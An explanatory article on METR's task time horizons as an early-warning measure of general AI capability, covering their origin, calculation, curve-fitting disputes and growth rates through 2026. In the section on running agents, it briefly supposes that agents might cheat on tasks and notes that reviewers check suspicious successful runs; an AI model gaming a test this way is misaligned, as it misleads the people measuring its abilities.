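# Task time horizons as an early warning of general AI capability

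## What a task time horizon is and why it might give early warning

A task time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human work. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of measurements on the website of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This means GPT-5 has roughly an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person that long. The best measured horizon has doubled every few months, and some people treat that growth as an early warning of AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

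The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to complete it, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed on half its attempts. An agent is an AI model that has tools and works in a loop, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is several times shorter. "Horizon" alone means the 50% figure.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, some of which suit the model better than others. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

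METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which tested models on 170 tasks of very different lengths, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. One of the 8-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

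### Why ordinary test scores fall short

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, usually scored by the share a model gets right. Once the best models score near 100%, the test no longer separates them, and a test hard enough to separate them gives every older model a score near zero. Kwa and colleagues considered this the most serious fault of existing benchmarks, because it rules out any meaningful comparison between GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. They also objected that test designers often pick questions that current models get wrong, which makes AI look weaker compared with people than it is.

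The ceiling on benchmark scores is an even bigger problem for forecasting. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can predict future models' scores, because the benchmarks that would challenge those models do not exist yet.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people gets around this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale. On that scale, GPT-2 has a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has a horizon of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common currency for very different kinds of task, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. But human time is only a rough measure of how hard a task is for AI. AI models fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve at a glance, and machines can quickly do some work that would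 take people an extremely long time.

Time horizons still have a ceiling, because a task suite, the fixed collection of tasks from which METR computes a horizon, can only place a model if it contains tasks that the model fails. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 but wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that even the larger one was nearly saturated. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Measuring in human time lets METR add longer tasks without starting a new scale. It did so in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on the update, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

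### Where the idea came from

The idea of measuring AI by how long tasks take humans predates METR's chart. Kwa and colleagues credit the proposal to Richard Ngo and note similar concepts in 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith, on the computing power of the human brain, and Ajeya Cotra, on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra's "horizon length" concerned training. The longer a model must work before anyone can judge the result, the more computation its training takes, so skill at long tasks should come late.

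In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed grading AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can, and Ngo wanted to replace that single threshold with a continuous scale. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it does better at most kinds of intellectual work than the majority of experts can when they have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI would have to beat people at recognizing objects and answering trivia, and a 1-hour AGI at exams, short articles and most tasks in office jobs. A 1-month AGI would have to found companies and make scientific discoveries. Ngo's scale ends at one year, where the system beats people at basically everything, because he argues that longer projects can almost always be split into parts that people can do without understanding the whole.

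Ngo gave several reasons to expect AI to handle shorter tasks before longer ones. Staying coherent over a long stretch is hard even for people. The longer a language model works, the further it drifts from its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and more calendar time, which leaves less data to learn from. In 2023, Ngo judged existing systems to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

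The discussion under Ngo's post covered most of what people later disputed about METR's trend. Ngo roughly forecast that t would increase tenfold every year and a half, so AI would be able to do coherent work over several days in six or seven years. One commenter expected the growth to speed up, partly because AI that is good at half-hour tasks would take over some AI research, and partly because skill at short tasks would carry over to long ones with little extra training. The commenter disagreed with Cotra on the second point, estimating that training transformative AI would take perhaps 10^29 arithmetic operations, and attributed an estimate of 10^36 to Cotra's side.

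Another commenter doubted that task length was the right measure at all. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon and thought the invention was beyond language models altogether. Ngo agreed that AI would not learn to do all month-long tasks at the same time, and replied only that it would learn to do them closer together than people would otherwise expect. The case for treating horizons as a sign of broad ability depends on this modest claim.

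*BRIDGE* (2026), a later paper on predicting task lengths, describes how METR put Ngo's idea into practice. METR narrowed the idea considerably. Its tasks are nearly all about software and AI research, whereas Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks. METR also requires an agent to reach a set standard half the time, rather than to beat most experts. Kwa and colleagues say that a system with a one-month horizon on software tasks is not a 1-month AGI, but that it might still be very capable in general, since different AI abilities have tended to rise together.

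### What a horizon does not mean

The chart is better known than its definition. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critical commentary on the 2025 paper, acknowledged that METR had not claimed its findings held for tasks in general, but complained that social media posts generalized them anyway. Sydney Von Arx, of METR's technical team, also told MIT Technology Review that "people are reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes this remark in a list of myths about the graph.

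The hours in a time horizon describe how hard a task is. The most common mistake is to read them as the time an agent can run on its own. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR explains that an agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, largely because it needs fewer steps and looks fewer things up.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. At that ratio, eight hours of contractor time is about half an hour to an hour and a half for someone who knows the code. Most jobs also involve other people, and results that no program can score. METR expects horizons to vary by several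 orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. For all these reasons, we can't infer from one horizon what share of jobs AI could do.

Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one without talking to each other. By contrast, METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only somebody who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. The distinction is not always clear, since finding a good way to split up a large project can be the hardest part of it.

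### Measuring general capability and predicting it

General capability means competence across most intellectual work, including work unlike the tests. It involves both breadth and level, and a system can have one without the other. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner gives the example of the first ChatGPT, from November 2022, which was clearly general in a way that earlier AI was not, yet below human level in most respects. A time horizon measures level on a fairly narrow range of work, so it is by design an incomplete measure of general capability.

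It could still be a leading indicator, which is a measure that changes before the thing it is used to predict, and early enough to be useful. Building permits are a leading indicator of housing because they rise months before the number of houses does. Horizons on software tasks would give similar warning if AI became good at software first and at most other work some time later. One reason to expect software to come first is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts at tasks. This works best on verifiable tasks, such as code and mathematics, whose results a program can check quickly and automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's coverage, notes that choosing a research direction is not verifiable in this way. If the method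 behind the gains in software does not work elsewhere, other abilities may follow very late, and the early signal would be a false alarm.

A number must meet a higher standard to serve as a tripwire than to inform a forecast. A tripwire is a measured value that, once reached, obliges the parties to take an agreed action, and states could in principle write one into a treaty. AI companies already have similar thresholds in their own rules. Anthropic's safety policy sets one that is met when overall AI progress runs twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automated research is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 the company stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from evidence METR had gathered inside the company that Anthropic had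 already crossed it.

A forecast depends mostly on the slope of the trend, which is more certain than the exact horizon values that matter most for a tripwire. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size, a little more than one doubling, is tolerable in a forecast that spans years but harder to accept in a legal limit.

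### The five links from the chart to a warning

To get from METR's chart to an early warning of general capability, five things have to hold.

1. The number is sound: a longer horizon means a more capable agent, and equal steps on the scale mean roughly the same thing. There is some doubt about the steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

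2. It grows predictably. A smooth curve through past models is not enough, because a warning needs forecasts that come true. In January 2026 Cotra, using METR's trend, guessed that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. By March, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative.

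3. It can be extended to very long tasks. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that the data leave plausible) from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are few, and METR has often had to guess how long they take people. The warning concerns AI that can do work lasting months, where timing people is harder still.

4. It reflects breadth, so that agents with long horizons on software also do well at work unlike the tests. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains, from different starting points. Its November 2026 update also included tasks that call for judgment, and there the models did poorly. Asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

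5. It moves early enough to act on. The time between a clear signal and the arrival of general capability has to be longer than the time that governments or companies need to respond. That margin could shrink as horizons grow, because agents that can do long research tasks can speed up AI research itself. Cotra calculated in November 2026 that if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

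## How a time horizon is calculated

To calculate a horizon, METR collects tasks, times people on them, runs an AI agent several times on each one, and fits a curve to the results. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a 50% success rate. METR used this procedure for TH1, its March 2025 task suite, and for TH1.1, the enlarged January 2026 suite. TH2, the November 2026 suite, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America.

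### The tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the first version of the paper that introduced the measure, took the 170 tasks of TH1 from three collections. The shortest come from Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), a set of 66 single steps in a developer's work, such as picking the shell script from four file names, that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. METR wrote this set because its other tasks start at about a minute, and early models such as GPT-3 fail everything longer than that. METR finished writing the SWAA tasks before seeing any AI attempt them, so it could not favour questions that models found easy or hard.

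Ninety-seven of the tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR had already timed people on. They take people from a minute to about 30 hours. One is to fix a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The agent gets written instructions, usually no longer than a few paragraphs, and often some starting code or data. It can do all the work by typing commands. METR chose most of these tasks to resemble useful work, rather than to be as hard as possible for AI.

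The last 7 tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine learning research that each take an expert about 8 hours. In one, the agent has to repair a language model with a faulty embedding, the layer that turns words into numbers.

TH1.1 has 228 tasks: 66 from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. HCAST accounts for all of the growth over the earlier version. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and a program scores each one.

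### Timing people

METR staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that stopped the clock when they chose an answer. For the longer tasks, METR relied on outside contractors who work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

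These people are new to each project, so they lack context. Kwa and colleagues define context as the knowledge that experienced employees use but the task description leaves out, such as memory of earlier bugs in the same package. METR tried to write tasks that need little context, but still suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the length is 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5. The geometric mean suits a scale on which every doubling counts the same, and a single very slow person raises it less than they would raise the ordinary average.

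Failed attempts do not count towards a task's length. In the data for TH1, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Where nobody succeeded, or METR had no usable attempt, METR uses an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Nguyen and Fithian count such estimates for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1. ErnestScribbler points out that METR's calculation treats every length as exact.

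For RE-Bench, METR fixed the time and measured the result. The contractors were told to do as well as they could, and METR set the length of every task at 8 hours. The passing score is the average score of the people who spent between 7 and 9 hours.

### Running the agents

METR turns a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action to it. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent on the task suite with limits on its time and on how much text it can process. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about 8 times on each task. METR now reports 6 runs per task, or roughly 1,000 per model. Reviewers check successful runs that look suspicious for cheating before the scores are final.

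METR counts every run as either a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, but some are scored on a continuous scale, and for those METR sets a pass threshold at human level. An agent that gets most of the way to the threshold gets no more credit than one that does nothing. In 2025 this mattered most for RE-Bench, where models often made some progress but rarely matched the experts.

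GPT-2 can't take in enough text to work as an agent, so Kwa and colleagues didn't run it on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They recorded a fail on every one because GPT-3, a far stronger model, had failed them all.

Making a horizon more precise requires more tasks. Repeating the same tasks does little, because an agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again. If the runs were independent, METR's fitted success rates would imply that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs are all passes or all fails. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% are.

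### Weighting and fitting the curve

Some tasks closely resemble each other and are grouped into families. One HCAST family consists of making crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can make a 3-by-3 crossword is more likely than average to manage a 5-by-5 one. To keep large families from dominating the results, METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. TH1.1 has 79 families, each with 1 to 20 tasks. METR reported in a March 2026 research note on the statistics behind its horizons that dropping the weights changes the results by less than 10%.

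METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the agent passes a task, and t is the length of the task in human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, in the same unit as t, and β is a positive number that determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, (t/h)^β is 1 for any β, so p is one half. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 2^β.

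A computer searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. More exactly, it maximizes the sum, over all tasks, of

w · (S · ln p + (1 − S) · ln(1 − p))

where w is the task's weight, S is the share of runs that the agent passed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The computer does this separately for each agent. It doesn't use the models' release dates, so nothing in the calculation forces later models to have longer horizons.

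The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. For 80%, p is 0.8, which requires (t/h)^β to be 1/4. The 80% time horizon is therefore

h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose that h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6. Then (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. For a 40-hour task, which is a full working week, (40/12)^0.6 is about 2.06, so the agent's chance of success is 1/3.06, or 33%. The curve is shallow, so the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The 40-hour figure is an extrapolation, because TH1.1 has no tasks that long.

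An agent can complete some tasks that are longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes but completed some tasks that take people more than 4 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary of the data by the research group Epoch AI, is therefore inaccurate when it introduces the horizon as the longest task that an agent has completed, though it goes on to describe the curve.

### The confidence interval

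A different set of tasks would have given a different horizon. To estimate how much the horizon could vary, METR uses a bootstrap, repeating the calculation on many random samples of its own data. For each sample, it draws families at random, putting each one back, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. The 95% confidence interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 samples to calculate a confidence interval for the growth trend.

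Cotra reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. It extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it because the suite has so few long tasks. If a sample leaves out some of the long tasks that the agent fails, little data is left to show where the agent's success rate drops to 50%.

Kwa and colleagues explain that the slope of the trend is more certain than any single horizon because the errors for different models tend to go in the same direction. For example, a sample with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. The interval for a single model reflects only the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, not possible errors in the human times or the shape of the curve.

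### A simpler curve: the half-life

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, proposed a different shape. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains. The success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

p = (1/2)^(t/h)

The horizon h becomes the agent's half-life, and there is no β. This pattern might arise because a long task is a chain of steps, and failure at any step can end the attempt. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task would then have only a 25% chance of completing two in a row, so being able to do 8-hour tasks doesn't mean it can do a 16-hour one.

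On Ord's curve the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For a horizon of 12 hours, that is about 3.9 hours instead of 1.2. The two curves agree only at the horizon itself:

| Length of task | METR's curve (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | Ord's curve (h = 12 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
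| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |

In May 2025, Ord compared the two curves by eye for six agents and judged that they fit about equally well overall. He preferred the half-life curve because it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon will be 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which is close enough to the prediction given the noise.

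METR's curve has since turned out to fit better than a constant failure rate. Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve with an extra number, k. A k of 1 means that the failure rate is constant, and a k below 1 means that it falls as the task goes on. For every model k was significantly below 1, typically about 0.6. METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Opus 4.6, which came out around the same time, also fits the half-life poorly. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour and 10 minutes, while a half-life implies 3.9 hours. METR later tried alternative curves, but these at most doubled the 80% horizons of recent models, which would still leave Opus 4.6 well short of that figure.

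Ord had noted in 2025 that a suite that mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length can produce this pattern even if the failure rate is constant within every task. Successes on long tasks then come mostly from the easy ones, so the success rate falls more slowly than any single half-life would allow. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that agents get steadier as they work or recover from their mistakes. The unanimous results that Nguyen and Fithian found suggest that tasks do differ a great deal in difficulty, even at the same length.

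People's success rates fall more slowly than AI agents' as tasks get longer, with a k of about 0.37 for people. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord suggested earlier that this may be because people are better at correcting mistakes, but the human figures combine people of different ability, which can also make the decline slower.

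### How much the choice of curve matters

METR's March 2026 note followed the discovery of an error in the curve fitting. The fitting had included regularization, a penalty that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty grew with β², so it made every curve shallower than the data warranted. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than its horizon, so the data fix the left side of the curve, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to make the 50% horizons of weak models too low.

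A second distortion remains because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a few seconds, and the fitting method penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the agent passes 90%, the fitting method flattens the whole curve to reduce the discrepancy. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

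METR showed the size of the effect by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell by a quarter, from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results on easy tasks. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. This happened only with Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite. Weaker models have enough tasks on both sides of their horizons to keep the curve stable.

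METR later tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks, and others assumed only that the curve was somewhat smooth. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by as much as 35%, but the new values were nearly always within the published confidence intervals.

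To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions on the missing family. The best predictions came from a logistic curve in which all models share the same slope, β, and only h varies. This curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. Estimating a separate β for each model evidently adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this result, finding that the shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

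If all models really do share the same slope, β, the 80% horizon gives no information beyond the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon, so it would be the same fraction of h for every model. That fraction would reflect the task suite, and would not show that one model is more reliable than another for its level of skill.

Nguyen and Fithian also dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They used a flexible curve with the same shape for all AI systems, and it predicted withheld results better than the fixed-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. The straight line is a better approximation for recent models, at least within the range of task lengths in the suite.

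### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, including all five from RE-Bench. A developer could train a model on them, deliberately or not, although METR asks developers not to. METR therefore recalculated each model's horizon using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

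RE-Bench accounts for nearly all of the drop. Claude Opus 4.5 passed half its runs on the problem of repairing the faulty embedding, and Opus 4.6 passed all of them. The pass rate rose from zero to 100% on another problem, from 25% to 100% on a third, and from 25% to 86% on a fourth. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's simple checks also found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR considers the scores legitimate, since RE-Bench is about optimization and Opus 4.6 seems especially good at it.

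Five tasks out of 228 added several hours to the longest horizon at the time. They had so much influence because all five are 8 hours long, and around that length the suite has few other tasks and the curve for Opus 4.6 is near 50%. METR concluded that the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. When two models' horizons differ by several hours, the difference can come from a handful of tasks that happen to suit one of them.

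### Why there is no 99% horizon

Much useful work requires a success rate far above 50%, so a 99% horizon would often be more informative. METR does not report one because its task suite cannot measure it reliably. Doing so would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to time people on accurately. It would also require many more tasks and almost no scoring mistakes. If one task in a set of 100 were broken and impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

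The alternative is to calculate a 99% horizon from the fitted curve, but the result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, while Ord's half-life gives about 10 minutes. Even the Weibull and logistic curves, which fit the data about equally well, give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, and Ord concluded that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". The only tasks short enough to test a 20-second horizon are those in SWAA, which are mostly multiple-choice questions and short completions. People also fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks, according to research METR cites.

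METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the ones it measures. Its evidence is that the 50% and 80% horizons had doubling times of 212 and 213 days in the 2025 paper. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because as long as β stays roughly the same from model to model, the formula makes every horizon a fixed multiple of h, so they all grow at the same rate. Growth in the 99% horizon depends on how fast agents stop failing very easy tasks, where METR's curve fits worst.

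## How fast horizons have grown, and what a doubling means

The longest measured horizon has risen from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Over the same years, METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from about 7 months to about 3.6 months. The table lists some of the main steps and the suite METR used to measure each one.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Suite |
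|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | TH1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | TH1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | TH1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | TH1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | TH1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | TH1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | TH1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | TH1 |
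| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | TH1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | TH2 |

Published figures for the same model can differ. The 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 comes from METR's report on GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Kwa and colleagues put o3 at 110 minutes, about 20% more. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, then lowered it to 12 hours in March 2026 after finding the error in its curve fitting. The figure for Opus 4.5 appears in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher.

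METR also warns readers not to treat the series as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published horizon. METR publishes horizons only for models that are already public. The TH1.1 chart ended in May 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on the same day as its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

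### Three estimates of the doubling time

| Models covered | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | TH1 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2023 to 2025 | TH1.1 | about 4.3 months | 7 times |
| Up to GPT-6 Astra | TH2 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The 7-month doubling time comes from the 2025 paper and covers models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using only those two models gives nearly the same result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes is 1,770 times GPT-2's 2 seconds, which is almost 11 doublings in 72 months, or one every 6.7 months. METR already suspected in 2025 that growth had sped up in 2024, but the evidence came from only about six models.

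TH1.1, which METR released on 29 January 2026, made the faster pace much clearer. METR built it because most TH1 tasks took people 8 hours or less, as its *Progress Report* (2026) explains, and the best models were failing fewer and fewer of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take 8 hours or more, only five have measured human times.

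Part of the difference between the doubling times of 7 months and 4.3 months comes from the new tasks. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 9 minutes on TH1 but only 4 minutes on TH1.1, while Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on both. The two models were released two years apart, so the doubling time between them is just under 5 months with the old GPT-4 figure and just under 4 with the new one. Changing the task suite can therefore shift a doubling time by about a month even when the models are the same.

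The newest estimate is from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Faisal, who relays a report in The Information, it gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

The periods behind these three figures overlap, so a single change of pace would produce the same sequence. The figures therefore don't show that each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose growth sped up once, in 2024, and then stayed at the new pace. An estimate that starts in 2019 would average five slow years with a short fast stretch. One that starts in 2023 would leave out most of the slow years and so give a shorter doubling time.

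The speed-up is hard to doubt. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the old pace, a little less than two doublings a year, implied a best horizon somewhat below 20 hours by the end of 2026. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, so within a year the old trend's prediction was too low by a factor of two, though the change to TH2 makes the comparison inexact.

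### How certain the slope is

An error that multiplies every human task time by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If every task really took people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon would double, and the line on the chart would move up without getting steeper. This is why ErnestScribbler found the doubling time so stable. Counting people's failed attempts, for example, raised horizons by 28 to 47% but hardly changed the rate of growth.

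An error that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate. Harder tasks may have gone to more skilled people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and METR's public data cannot rule out. Those people would have finished sooner than an average contractor, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. METR would then have underestimated both the horizons of the best models and the rate of growth.

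The measured doubling time can also depend on the success rate used. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 six months later, the 50% horizon grew from 2 hours 17 minutes to 12 hours, a doubling every 2.5 months. The 80% horizon grew from 25 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes, a doubling every 4 months. The difference more likely comes from failures on very easy tasks, which distort the estimates, than from reliability falling behind. The gap closes when those failures are excluded. Opus 4.6 then has a 50% horizon of 9 hours, which implies a doubling every 3 months, and an 80% horizon of just over 2 hours, which implies a doubling about every 2.6 months.

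### Exponential growth and its rivals

If horizons grow exponentially, they form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. If they grew linearly, gaining the same number of minutes each month, the line would flatten. The line bends upwards if growth is faster than exponential, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling took 4 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months.

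METR compared three of these shapes in its 2025 paper, using models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because horizons have shown no sign of slowing. Early data can't show where such a curve will level off, because tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling, but horizons could still level off.

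Most of the evidence for a faster pace arrived after METR made this comparison. Epoch AI's more recent *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of AI progress, including the logarithm of the TH1.1 horizons. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier models only, checked its predictions for the following months, then added one more data point and repeated. This method judges curves by how well they forecast, rather than by how well they match past data, as an ordinary fit does.

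Three measures showed acceleration: the METR data, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Across the three, separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and for all other models performed best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. A single exponential did not do best on the METR data.

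Several curves that bend continuously upwards fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Jonas Moss, whose analysis Nguyen and Fithian cite, had argued in February 2026 that METR's data cannot distinguish between the possible trajectories. The data favour a speed-up over a constant pace, but they do not favour a single change of pace over continuing acceleration.

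One early forecast of continuing acceleration was wrong. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, included a faster-than-exponential curve on which the 80% horizon reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, a commenter in the thread started by tdo considered GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against that curve. In February 2026, Opus 4.6's was still only about 1 hour 10 minutes. These results are evidence against the curve's timing, but slower acceleration would still fit the data.

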